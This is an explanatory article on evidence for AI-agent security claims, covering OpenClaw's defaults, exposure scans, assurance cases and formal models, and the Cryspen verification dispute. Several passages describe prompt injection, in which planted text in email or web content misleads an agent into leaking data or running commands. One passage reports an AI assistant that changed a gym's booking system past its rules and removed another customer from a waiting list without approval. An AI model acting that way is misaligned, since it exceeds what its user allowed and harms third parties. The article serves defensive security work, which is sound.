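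Strict rules also make the agent less useful. David C cites a suggestion by Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading a contractor's quote could not open his rivals' quotes, which would have prevented the leak in the practice's entry 2. But it also couldn't compare the quotes, and the office may have wanted an agent for that job. The Record reported on one proposal from social media whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

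OpenAI uses a less restrictive approach in ChatGPT. When its software detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This keeps the agent more useful, but it relies on the software detecting the transfer and, when asked to confirm, on the user reading the request carefully.

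A developer who enforces a rule in code, as with a sandbox, can make a bounded claim about that rule. Training, classifiers and approval work only some of the time, so the developer should measure and report how often each one works.

### Wording the claim

Reporting a 0.1% attack success rate as "blocks 99.9% of prompt injections" would mislead readers. They would assume the figure covers every attack and any number of attempts, but the test measured single attempts from one set of attacks. "Helps protect against prompt injection" avoids the false precision but gives the operator no estimate of risk to plan with.

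A better claim gives counts as well as the test conditions, so that readers can work out the uncertainty for themselves. It also tells the operator what to do about the attacks that get through. For the invented agent, again with invented results, it could read:

> On October 1, 2026, we tested version 4.2 with the June 2026 release of its default model and all safeguards on. Attackers, who could revise their text after each failure, misled the agent in 3 of 200 email and web tasks on the first attempt and in 22 of 200 within 50 attempts. New attacks may succeed more often, so we recommend giving the agent access only to data you could accept it leaking or deleting.

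## Matching each claim to evidence

A count such as 3 successful attacks in 200 tasks suits a defence that fails some of the time. But developers also claim that certain things can't happen at all. A run of failed attacks is weak support for such a claim, because a system that doesn't do something in one situation may still do it in another. Wheeler (2018), in *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern*, calls this kind of claim a negative property. He also calls security an emergent property because it depends on how all the parts of a system interact. Testing one part therefore can't establish that the system is secure. He recommends that developers write an assurance case.

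### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case consists of a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument, and the assumptions they all depend on. If one of those assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if every test passed.

Take the claim "an unauthenticated caller cannot run a command", where "unauthenticated" means without a valid login. The developer of the invented agent would first have to bound it:

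> In version 4.2 with default settings, someone who can reach the agent's network port but has no valid login cannot use that port to run a shell command.

The argument covers each way a request can arrive. Suppose the port has three entry points: the control page, an interface for scripts, and a connection for paired phones. A request without a login can't reach the command tool if these are the only entry points, each one checks the login before doing anything else, and the check refuses everyone when it is broken.

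| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption (the step fails if this is false) |
|---|---|---|
| We know every entrance | A script lists every address the code opens, and a reviewer compares the list with the documentation | No plug-in opens an entrance of its own |
| Each entrance checks the login first | Tests send each entrance a command with no login, a wrong one and an expired one, and expect a refusal | The published release contains the code that the developer tested |
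| The check fails closed | A test deletes the login settings and expects the agent not to start | The settings can't disappear while the agent is running |
| The operator's settings match the defaults | A command compares them and prints any differences | No proxy in front of the agent supplies a login for every visitor |

The words "use that port" limit the claim. A stranger who emails the architecture practice never touches the port, but his email may cause the model to run his command even if every row of the table holds. Someone who read only the short version of the claim wouldn't expect this. The developer needs a separate claim for email, based on a measured success rate.

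Wheeler applies the method to the website where open-source projects apply for a best-practices badge. One claim is that only the owner of an email address and the site's administrators can see it. To support this claim, the case lists the places where the code could reveal an address and names the automated tests for them. It also gives a search command that readers can run on the code to check whether the list is complete, so they don't have to take the developer's word for it.

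Some assurance cases contain much less. Eclipse's *Assurance Case*, for an open-source project, addresses the risk of insecure design by citing itself and a design document as proof that security was "a primary consideration". This is circular, and it doesn't show which design decision stops which attack. Wheeler warns that having an assurance case doesn't make a system secure, and that the people who rely on one may still disagree about whether it is good enough.

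### What the OpenSSF badge requires

The badge comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and has several levels. According to OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)*, a silver project must publish an assurance case containing a threat model, the trust boundaries, and arguments that the project applied secure design principles and countered common programming weaknesses. It must separately document the security users "can and cannot expect" from the software, which is close to a scope statement.

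Other silver criteria require evidence directly. The automated tests must run at least 80% of the program's statements if a suitable free tool can measure this, and the project must have added tests for at least half the bugs it fixed in the past six months.

OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* describes the badge as voluntary self-certification. A silver badge therefore means that the project says it has published an argument. The buyer still has to follow the link and read the argument, or find someone who can.

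A project that isn't ready for a full case could start with OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026). It requires projects that have made a release to describe all external interfaces and assess the most likely and most damaging security problems. The interface description supplies the list of entrances that the example above depends on.

### What each kind of evidence can support

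A unit test runs one piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can support the claim that the login check refuses an expired login. Wheeler recommends negative tests, which attempt something forbidden and pass only if the software refuses. He suggests that tests might cover 80% of program statements in a low-assurance system and 90% in a more demanding one. These percentages measure how much of the existing code ran, so coverage can reach 100% even if a programmer forgot the login check at one entry point.

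Code review can find a missing check because a reviewer can ask what should be there. The reviewer can also search for the same mistake elsewhere. This would have helped in OpenClaw, where the same error about senders' identities accounted for 13 advisories across its chat adapters. A review supports a claim about the version and files the reviewer read. Readers should also know whether the reviewer wrote any of the code.

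A configuration check examines the settings on one machine and can't find programming flaws. Unlike a test in the developer's laboratory, though, it covers the operator's own installation, where a sound version of the agent may be running with the login disabled.

In a penetration test, a developer hires people to attack the running system for a limited time. The testers can combine small weaknesses in several parts, as in the chain of three OpenClaw flaws. Testing each part alone would probably miss such combinations. If the testers fail, the developer can claim that these people didn't get in with the access and number of days they had. The phrase "passed a penetration test" omits who the testers were, what access they had and how long they tried, and it may also omit that they were told to stay away from the chat channels.

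A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and it can run for years. Each accepted report is strong evidence that a flaw existed, but a month without reports is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody looked, the reward was too low, or the rules excluded some kinds of flaws, as OpenClaw's reporting policy excludes prompt injection by itself.

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a description of a system always satisfies a stated rule. It can justify a claim that something never happens, which testing usually can't, but only for the description and only if its assumptions hold. Wheeler would like it combined with extensive testing of those assumptions, but thinks the cost exceeds the benefit for many systems.

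### OpenClaw's formal models

OpenClaw is one of the few agent projects to publish claims of this kind. As of October 28, 2026, OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists eight groups of claims about logins, approvals, pairing and message routing. The models use TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them.

A program called TLC starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible step, and checks that a chosen rule holds in each state it reaches. If the rule fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure, known as a counterexample trace. The search can finish only if the number of states is finite, so whoever writes the model has to set limits, such as two senders and three waiting requests.

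OpenClaw claims that the number of pending pairing requests on a channel can't exceed a cap, even when requests overlap. Suppose the cap is three, two requests are waiting, and two more arrive together. The software handles each new request in two steps. It counts the waiting requests, then adds the new one if there is room. The four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them, the software finishes one request before starting the other, and the cap holds. In the other four, it does both counts before adding either request, finds room each time, and ends up with four waiting requests.

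An ordinary test that sends one request after another tries only the harmless orders, while TLC tries all six. In OpenClaw's passing model, the count and the addition form a single step that nothing can interrupt. OpenClaw pairs it with a deliberately broken model that separates the two, where TLC should find one of the bad orders.

A model can pass because its rule is too weak to detect a violation, or because the model never reaches the dangerous situation. The broken model guards against both problems. If the same rule catches a planted bug, the developer knows that the rule can detect at least that bug. OpenClaw lists 18 models that should pass and 17 that should fail.

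Another claim is more relevant to the unauthenticated caller. OpenClaw states that an outsider may be able to take over a Gateway that listens beyond loopback without a login, and that requiring a token or password blocks attackers who don't have it. Of the three models of this claim, two should pass, including one of a protected Gateway, and the third should fail. In an assurance case, these results could support the login's design but not show that the code implements it at every entrance, so the tests for each entrance would still be needed.

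OpenClaw warns that its models are separate from its TypeScript code and can drift from it, that TLC's results hold only within the states it explored, and that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration. It also states that the models don't verify the full implementation or prove OpenClaw secure in all respects.

*clawdbot-formal-models*, by vignesh07, included early work on drift between the models and the agent's code. An unofficial mirror of the project's introduction, dated January 28, 2026, describes a script that extracted the names and groupings of tools from the code for comparison with the model. A planned automatic check would fail whenever these lists no longer matched. It would catch a renamed tool but not a change in login logic.

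### Results that nobody outside can rerun

On May 30, 2026, OpenClaw's documentation explained how to download the models from a public repository and run them with Java. By July 8, it warned that GitHub returned "Repository not found", but it still listed the commands. The October 28 copy describes the repository as "not publicly reachable" and the instructions for reproducing the results as unavailable. It advises readers to ask the maintainers for a current location and notes that OpenClaw's automated tests don't run the models.

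The wording of the claims also changed. In May, OpenClaw's "north star", or goal, was a machine-checked argument that it enforces its security policy. By July, OpenClaw wrote that the models "give" such an argument for specific high-risk paths. The later claim is narrower than the goal but describes something already achieved, and by the time it appeared on the page, readers could no longer check it.

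A change to one claim about direct messages is harder to explain. In May and July, OpenClaw claimed that routing kept direct-message sessions isolated by default. In October, it stated that a single owner's direct messages share one session by default, and that operators with several users have to choose isolation. The models listed as evidence have the same names as before. Perhaps somebody corrected a sentence that had described the models badly, or perhaps the author updated the models and kept their names. A reader can't tell which without the files, and the difference matters to a team that relied on the earlier claim.

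The results may still be true. Repositories disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a renamed account, and the paired design was good. A reader can conclude that someone on the project thought carefully about these eight areas and reported that the models behaved as expected. The list is also useful to a tester, who can turn the claim about pending requests into a test of the real software.

But the results can't serve as evidence in an assurance case for a current release, because readers can't see which limits TLC worked within, which assumptions the models contain, or which version of the code they describe. Version 2.0 came out on August 30, after the July notice that the repository was unreachable. Until the files return, it is accurate to write that OpenClaw reports that its models passed. It would be inaccurate to write that OpenClaw's login is formally verified, as it would have been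 even in May.

A developer can avoid this problem with little effort by storing the models, the checker and the log of each run with the release. OpenClaw has suggested publishing logs and counterexample traces from automatic runs in the future.

### The dispute over Cryspen's verified code

Public proofs can also contain mistakes, but outsiders have a chance to find them. Cryspen develops cryptographic software, including libcrux, a library it has formally verified in part. In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company, CE Labs (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), so some accounts of the dispute now use that name.

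The criticism began on February 5 with *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) by Symbolic Software, which sells audits of cryptographic code. The company quoted marketing that described libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". It pointed out that the library had given different results on different machines in November 2025, and that the only advisory came from a third party. It also reported four new flaws in Cryspen's libraries and later added a fifth. It argued that careful review and testing would have caught them, and that the word "verified" had led users to expect more than the proofs delivered.

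Cryspen's chief research scientist answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He explained that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users also have to trust the verification tools, the compiler and the system libraries. He took the blame for the bug in unverified code that affected different machines. He also described an older library, HACL*, with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, the mathematical descriptions that the code is proved to match. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified parts.

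Verification lets reviewers concentrate on the code without proofs, which is a strong argument for it. Bhargavan said that Cryspen had always explained its methods to customers but was revising its documentation to make the limits clearer. He also wrote of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day and reported three errors. Two were in the specification for a key-exchange method. One of these turned a zero into 832, where the official standard requires zero. libcrux's running code did the calculation correctly, so a completed proof should have exposed the mismatch, but Cryspen's build settings accepted that proof without checking it. The third error was a false statement in another proof, which the settings also skipped by default. Cryspen's status table listed both skipped modules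 as verified.

Bhargavan's sentence is still true if "verified code" means running code with proofs that a computer has checked. By that definition, though, the status table was wrong to include modules whose proofs had been skipped. If the table was right to call them verified, then the verified code included a module whose specification contradicted the standard. OpenSSF warns projects that seek its badge of this risk: "Even formal methods can fail if the specifications or assumptions are wrong."

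The two sides also disagree about the automatic checks. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepts a proposed change only after all the code has been reverified. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that turned on the checks skipped for slow modules. Both statements could be true only if "all the code" excludes those modules.

Cryspen's Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient while his small team investigated. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of publishing before there was time for fixes, and Symbolic Software replied that Cryspen had blocked the account it used to submit them. Still, Cryspen did repair flaws that Symbolic Software reported. An advisory listed by GCVE, a vulnerability database, credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software as the first to report two of them, and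 Symbolic Software (2026) confirmed two more fixes in March.

Symbolic Software sells audits and released a competing library in May, so its remarks about motives should be discounted. But it named the files and lines, so anyone with the skill can check the errors. A later count partly supports both sides. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen flaws in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's experience that most bugs occur there, and the other four were in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, and attributes the differences between the projects to documentation, clear scope and whether the proofs run automatically.

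OpenClaw's caveats are more careful than the marketing that Symbolic Software quoted. But outsiders can't inspect OpenClaw's models while the repository is unreachable, whereas Symbolic Software could copy libcrux and read the specification line by line.

### From common claims to the least evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed for claims that agent developers often make. The evidence has to come from the release named in the claim.

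| Claim | Least evidence that would justify it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Listens only on loopback by default" | A scan from another machine finds no open port after a fresh install on each supported operating system | Operators who change the setting |
| "An unauthenticated caller cannot run a command" | An assurance case with a refusal test for every entrance, and a review by someone who didn't write the code | Strangers' text that reaches the model |
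| "Sandboxed commands can't change files outside the folder" | Failed attempts to do so on each supported system, and a test of what happens when the sandbox can't start | Unknown kernel flaws, and tools outside the sandbox |
| "Users can't read each other's conversations" | Tests in which one account tries every tool on another's data, and a penetration test by outsiders who have an ordinary account | Anyone with access to the server |
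| "Resists prompt injection" | A measured success rate for adaptive attackers, with the model, tasks, attempts and safeguards named | New kinds of attack |
| "Your data stays on your machine" | A review of every outgoing connection in the code, and a recording of network traffic during ordinary tasks with a local model | A misled agent that sends files with its own tools |
| "Independently audited" | A public report that names the auditor, version, scope, dates and unfixed findings | Everything outside the scope |
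| "Formally verified" | Public models or proofs, a list of the properties and trusted parts, and a log showing that no check was skipped | Errors in the specification, and all unverified code |
| "No known vulnerabilities" | A dated search of advisories for the agent and its components, and no unfixed private reports | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| "Secure" | None, because the word names nothing to test | Everything |

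A small project won't be able to afford all of this evidence, but it can limit its claims to what it can support. If two volunteers can't pay for a penetration test, they can drop the claim about private conversations and write that anyone with an account may be able to read other users' messages. They can probably write refusal tests for three entrances in a weekend and claim that, in the tests for version 4.2, those entrances refused every request without a valid login.

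## Defaults, warnings and tools left open to the internet

Login tests matter most when strangers can reach the agent. OpenClaw first tried to prevent such access with a warning. In an early SECURITY.md, it said its web interface was intended for local use only and was "not hardened for public exposure". It also made public exposure out of scope for vulnerability reports, so its security claims depended on operators following the warning.

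Researchers who scanned the internet in early 2026 found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control pages. They also found many copies of Ollama, a free program that runs language models on people's own hardware and can supply the model an agent uses.

### Scans of Ollama

Ollama listens only on loopback by default, so other machines can't connect until the operator changes a setting. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find installations where someone had changed it. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning (The Hacker News, 2026).

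A host counted as exposed if the scanners could reach Ollama on it from the internet. The total includes every host they saw during those 293 days, however briefly. About 36% appeared only once, while 13% appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. If the scanners recorded each host at most once a day, they saw about 24,700 on an average day, or a seventh of the total. One machine may also count as several hosts, since home internet addresses can change.

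Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelOne considers the most serious risk when anyone can connect without a login. The tool-calling label shows that the model can request tools, but not that a program was connected to run them.

Reaching a host also doesn't prove that a stranger can use it. In an earlier scan, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 Ollama instances and sent each two harmless questions. About 1,500 answered at least one. The others weren't necessarily protected, since some may have had no model installed or responded too slowly. More than a quarter of the instances used a port other than Ollama's default, so a scan of only the default port would have missed them.

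### Scans of OpenClaw

SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, published a report on its OpenClaw scan on February 9, 2026. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an outside review, compares the report with OpenClaw's code. According to the review, the scanners recognised control pages by their browser-tab icons and by names in certificates and domain records. They found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses.

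Techzine reports that the first search found 24,034 exposed OpenClaw instances and that the exposure grew during the study. A press article about the same report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, already put the count above 135,000. Some of the growth may reflect better searching, because the first search used only page titles.

"Exposed" here meant that the scanners could find the control page. OpenClaw's *Docker* instructs the operator to open that page and then enter the login token, so the page loads without a login. A scanner can therefore count an installation as exposed whether it has a strong login or none.

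Figures for vulnerable installations need similar care because they differ between sources. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of deployments are vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% are vulnerable in general. The outside review lists 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, or 32% of the 40,214 instances. SecurityScorecard may have calculated these shares at different times or with different definitions. The review found the scanning method plausible but couldn't check the shares against the code.

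Of the instances found, 78% still displayed the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, so they predated the fixes for the flaws described in SecurityScorecard's report. OpenClaw took its present name only eleven days before the report, so some of these operators may have been just a couple of weeks behind on updates. A safer default or a new check in the latest release still would not have protected them.

### How much the warning achieved

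Operators exposed OpenClaw to the internet despite the warning. The scans can't show how many operators the warning deterred, because they had no comparison group of operators who never saw it. They also counted only exposed installations, so they can't show what share of all operators ignored the advice.

OpenClaw's advice on public access was confusing. In the SECURITY.md for version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw told operators not to expose the Gateway publicly, but for remote access it recommended an SSH tunnel or "Tailscale serve/funnel" with a strong login. Tailscale is a service for building private networks. Its Serve feature shares a program within the private network, while Funnel publishes it on the internet. By May, OpenClaw listed Funnel among the exposures that operators should "fix immediately".

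An operator who chose Funnel in February could therefore have followed the recommendation and broken the rule above it. Funnel passes outside connections to the Gateway from the same machine, so the Gateway can listen only on loopback while anyone in the world can open the agent's login page.

### Whether OpenClaw is local by default

Sources disagree about OpenClaw's default network address. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw listened by default on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface on the machine. A Cloud Security Alliance paper also describes a default that accepted outside connections. But OpenClaw's documentation gives loopback as the default.

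Most of the disagreement disappears once the installation method is clear:

| Date | Installed directly on the machine | Installed with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Loopback, according to the outside review of version 2026.2.6-3 | The Docker Compose file opens the Gateway to the local network |
| May 2026 | Loopback | The manual instructions set the address to "lan", meaning all interfaces |
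| August and September 2026 | Loopback | Container images accept outside connections by default, and the setup script chooses "lan" |

SecurityScorecard's statement is right for the Docker setup but wrong for a direct installation of the February version. It may also have been right for some older installations, since according to the outside review, versions from before the January changes may have been more permissive.

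Defaults also determine where OpenClaw's Gateway listens when its intended address fails. *Network Security*, a third-party description of OpenClaw's code, lists an earlier "tailnet" mode that was meant to listen on a Tailscale address. If that address and loopback both failed, the Gateway could fall back to every interface. In September, OpenClaw described a safer fallback, in which the Gateway uses loopback if Tailscale isn't running.

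OpenClaw uses "lan" in Docker because loopback inside a container refers to the container itself, and a browser on the operator's machine couldn't open a control page bound to it. OpenClaw notes that the image alone doesn't publish a port on the host, but other containers on the same network may still be able to connect. If the operator publishes the port in Docker's usual way, the host accepts connections on all its addresses. A home router will often block outsiders, but a rented server with a public address may be reachable from the internet immediately.

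The control page can work without this exposure. ops-library's *OpenClaw Deploy* describes an installer that publishes the container's port only on the host's loopback address, so a browser on the host can connect but other machines can't. OpenClaw's own setup could do the same and make access from other machines a separate opt-in.

Until it does, this sentence would be accurate for both methods:

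> If you install OpenClaw directly, its Gateway accepts connections only from your machine by default. The Docker setup may also accept connections from other machines, so it's worth checking which addresses its port is open on.

The sentence names the Gateway because other components can have their own network ports. GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026) lists a February advisory about a relay for OpenClaw's browser extension. The relay was meant to be local but could accept outside connections. Supporting a claim about the whole product requires scanning every port on the machine.

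### Checking the configuration

OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command gives operators more specific help than a general warning. It checks their settings for problems such as a missing login, a Gateway that listens beyond loopback, credential files that others can read, and open chat groups whose members can direct powerful tools. The audit may also reveal a setting that an operator changed months ago and forgot.

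Someone has to run it, though, and an operator who missed the warning may also miss OpenClaw's advice to run it regularly and after configuration changes. An old release also has only the checks that existed when it came out.

The command's `--fix` option restricts open groups to an allowlist, turns the removal of secrets from logs back on, and tightens file permissions. OpenClaw's description of the option doesn't mention closing a network port or adding a login. The outside review still recommends the option to operators worried about exposure. An operator who sees it fix several problems could easily assume that the Gateway is now private.

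The audit also runs from inside the machine. Its `--deep` option tries to contact the running Gateway, but that doesn't show what a stranger could reach through a router, a cloud provider's firewall or Docker's forwarding rules. For servers that use Docker, OpenClaw also tells operators to scan their public address and check that only the intended ports are open. A clean audit can support the claim that the command found no known risky settings, and the outside scan can support a claim about which ports were reachable that day.

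### Refusing to start without a login

A mandatory startup check works even if the operator reads nothing. The Gateway won't start if she sets it to listen beyond loopback without configuring a login. According to the outside review, OpenClaw strengthened this check on January 26 by also requiring an actual token or password. Until then, the check had rejected only installations where the login mode was "none".

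Ollama shows why a login is useful as a second protection. Like OpenClaw, it listens only on the loopback address by default, but SentinelOne describes exposed hosts that strangers could use without logging in. Changing the network address was enough to expose them. On a current OpenClaw installation, the same change leaves the login in place.

OpenClaw also extended the login requirement to connections from the same machine, known as loopback connections. The February version that the review examined required no login for these because it trusted the local machine. By May, the setup program generated a token for loopback installations too. This matters when a tunnel or proxy on the machine forwards outside requests, because these can look local.

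OpenClaw's original warning told operators not to expose the Gateway publicly, but the startup check still blocks them only if they expose it without a login. OpenClaw says it "keeps deployment flexibility by design" and uses the audit to flag risky non-local setups. A stricter block would interfere with legitimate uses, such as connecting from a phone on a home network, because the software can't easily determine from a network address alone which connections will remain private.

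A login can also be weak or faulty. A check that tests only whether a token exists would accept a sample token copied from a tutorial. GitLab lists a flaw in versions before 2026.2.21 that let some callers on trusted networks use parts of the Gateway without the required token or password. The developer can therefore claim that the Gateway won't start in one dangerous configuration, but needs separate evidence that the login keeps unauthorized people out.

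### Settings named "dangerously"

OpenClaw puts the word "dangerously" in the names of many settings that remove protections. An operator who types `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`, which turns off the identity check for devices opening the control page, sees the warning as she makes the choice. A colleague can also search the configuration for the word, and the audit reports several of these settings.

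But someone other than the operator may have made the choice. The OpenClaw quick start by E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, includes a ready-made command that turns this setting on and makes the Gateway listen beyond loopback. The guide labels the settings insecure and uses a token for login. Still, a reader who copies the command can finish the setup without considering why OpenClaw gave the setting that name.

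Other risky settings have ordinary names. An operator can set the network address to `lan` or the direct-message policy to `open`, and neither word makes clear how much access it may give to strangers. A warning in a setting's name also doesn't help when the risky option is the default. The sandbox is off when the agent is installed, so the operator never types a setting to turn it off.

### Defaults that favour convenience

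OpenClaw also lets the agent run shell commands without approval by default. In its May guide, OpenClaw calls this default "intentional UX" (user experience) and says it isn't a vulnerability by itself.

The reasoning is that the owner could run any of those commands herself. Asking her about each one would slow the agent down and could lead to approval fatigue. Turning on the sandbox is also inconvenient, because it requires Docker and limits workspace access.

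On a direct installation, OpenClaw by default runs shell commands without a sandbox and without asking the owner for approval. The objection is that a planted instruction could lead the model to choose a command that the owner would have refused. Either default would be easier to defend if the other protection were on. Claude Code can ask for approval less often when its sandbox confines the commands, and an agent without a sandbox can at least ask first.

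The outside review contradicts the official guide on approvals. It criticises SecurityScorecard for not mentioning that OpenClaw requires human confirmation by default. The default may have changed, since the review covers a February release and the guide dates from May. But the review cites no code for this claim, although it does for its claims about loopback and the login, so it isn't a reliable source on approvals in a current installation.

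OpenClaw overstates the protection these defaults provide on its security landing page. After describing loopback, pairing and group allowlists, it tells readers, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". The defaults limit who can connect to the agent or give it instructions, but not what the agent can do after it reads a malicious email. An operator who wants to use the agent with her mailbox could therefore be too reassured. A more accurate sentence would be "Those defaults keep most strangers from messaging your agent".

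### What a fresh installation supports

The default settings determine which claims a developer can make to someone who has just installed the agent. These examples use OpenClaw's published defaults and assume the agent has access to the shell tool.

| Default | Supported claim | Claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A direct installation listens on loopback | "Other machines can't connect directly to the Gateway" | "Outsiders can't influence your agent" |
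| The Docker setup uses "lan" | "Other machines may be able to reach the login" | "Local only by default" |
| The Gateway requires a login | "The Gateway is designed to refuse callers without a valid login" | "Only you can give the agent instructions" |
| The sandbox is off | "You can turn on a sandbox for shell commands" | "Runs commands in a sandbox" |
| Commands run without approval | "The agent can run commands without asking you" | "You approve every command" |

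A landing page that advertised both "local by default" and "runs in a container" would combine the advantages of two different installations. In a direct installation, the Gateway is harder to reach, but commands run with the operator's access to the machine. In the Docker installation, other machines may reach the Gateway, but the container limits which host files its commands can use. The container doesn't protect everything valuable, because the folders it mounts include one that holds the agent's login tokens.

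A claim about what software does "by default" may not hold for an upgraded installation. The May version of OpenClaw's local setup program separates direct-message conversations by sender if the operator hasn't chosen a setting, but it keeps any existing choice. This avoids breaking a working setup, but two operators with the same version can have different protection. A developer who improves a default should therefore tell existing users how to check and change their setting.

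## Setting the conditions for public access

A new operator starts with the developer's defaults but may later want to reach the agent from her phone, share it with colleagues or put it on a public website. A release gate is a set of conditions that an agent must meet before someone widens access to it. The developer can use a gate to decide which kinds of access a release supports, and the operator can use it to decide whether her installation is ready.

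### Four stages of access

| Stage | New attacker | Claim that stops holding |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | Anyone who writes text that the agent reads, and other accounts on the machine | "Nobody but me can influence the agent" |
| Private network with a login | An infected laptop, a guest on the Wi-Fi, or someone with a stolen password | "Other machines can't connect to the agent" |
| Invited users | A colleague who pries or turns hostile, or someone who takes over her account | "Only the operator can give the agent instructions" |
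| Anyone | A stranger who can try as often as he likes and return under a new name | "We know everyone who can give the agent instructions" |

Each stage of access adds new attackers to those from the earlier stages. Requiring a login on the office network does not stop a supplier from hiding an instruction in an invoice, and that risk remains when the agent opens to the public.

OpenClaw's list of allowed senders controls who can set the agent to work, but by default the model also receives quoted messages and chat history from people who aren't on the list. If an allowed colleague replies to an outsider in a group chat, the outsider's message may reach the model along with hers. Operators can filter this text by changing a setting.

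The risk also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that tells strangers a shop's opening hours may be less dangerous than a private one with access to a shell and a mailbox. OpenClaw tells operators never to combine shared direct messages with broad tool access. Its "hardened baseline" turns off the shell, file and automation tools, and the operator can then restore them for each agent she trusts. An operator can therefore remove tools from an agent when she opens it to more people.

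### Staged deployment in the 2026 joint guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "progressive deployment", in which an organisation starts with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and gives the agent more access and independence in phases. This limits the early risk while operators and users learn what the agent does badly. The organisation keeps evaluating the agent and uses the results to decide when to widen its access and when to withdraw it after a failure.

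The agencies recommend expanding the agent's powers in stages, whereas the four stages above concern who can use it. An operator needs both kinds of staging, since either more powers or a wider audience can turn a tolerable risk into a serious one. The recommendations on progressive deployment don't name stages or set thresholds, so each organisation has to define its own.

The agencies set a stricter overall limit, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also consider evaluation methods so immature that gaps in them can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If that is right, an operator can't settle everything by testing before launch, but starting small limits the damage from whatever the tests missed.

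A case from August shows why the choice of task matters even when an agent has only one user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer, who had never used it, from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

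### Eleven conditions and how to check them

The conditions below assume that the agent keeps its shell, files and email. Once a condition applies, it also applies at every later stage.

| Condition | Needed before opening to | How to check | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login fails closed | Private network | Remove the login settings and confirm that the agent won't start, then try every entrance without a login | Pass or fail |
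| Update route | Private network | Install a release on a copy of the machine and reverse it; record how long fixes take to reach the real one | Threshold: days |
| Tested shutdown | Private network | Stop the agent from another device during a long task, then confirm that its credentials no longer work | Threshold: minutes |
| No unresolved serious advisory | Private network | Compare the installed version with published advisories on the day of the decision | Pass or fail, after defining "serious" |
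| Isolation on by default | Invited users | On a fresh installation, try to change a file outside the permitted folder, then disable the sandbox software and confirm that commands don't run | Pass or fail |
| Secrets out of the agent's reach | Invited users | Put a fake password where the real ones are and ask the agent to find it | Pass or fail |
| Restricted egress | Invited users | From inside the sandbox, try to reach an unlisted site, both through the proxy and around it | Pass or fail |
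| Logging | Invited users | Trace a past action to the person who asked for it, then have the agent try to change the log | Pass or fail, plus a threshold for how long to keep records |
| Limits on cost and actions | Invited users | Exceed each limit on purpose | Threshold: money and number of actions |
| Separation between users | Invited users, unless they may all see everything; always for the public | Log in as one test user and try every tool on another's data | Pass or fail |
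| Outside testing | Anyone | Read the testers' report for its scope, dates and unfixed findings | Threshold: days of testing and access given |

The login check should include requests that arrive through a proxy. When the login is off, OpenClaw rightly rejects requests that come through a proxy the operator hasn't listed as trusted.

The gate's "isolation on by default" condition applies slightly differently to developers and operators. A developer judges the settings a new user gets, so OpenClaw and Claude Code would both fail because they leave the sandbox off. An operator of either can still pass by turning the sandbox on and making sure that commands stop if it breaks.

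Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy outside the agent's sandbox that adds the credential to each outgoing request, so the agent can use an account without seeing the credential. Anthropic also warns that a folder of code can expose credentials even if the agent has read-only access, and lists common files to remove before sharing the folder. These steps prevent theft of the credentials, but a misled agent can still misuse the account through the proxy, so the operator also has to restrict what the account may do.

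Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network connection and can reach the outside only through a local channel to a proxy on the host, which can enforce a list of approved sites and record the traffic. Some operators only tell programs to use a proxy, but a few programs ignore that setting. Such a program can't connect from a container without a network, but it may bypass the filter if a network is available. The egress check therefore tries to connect both through the proxy and directly.

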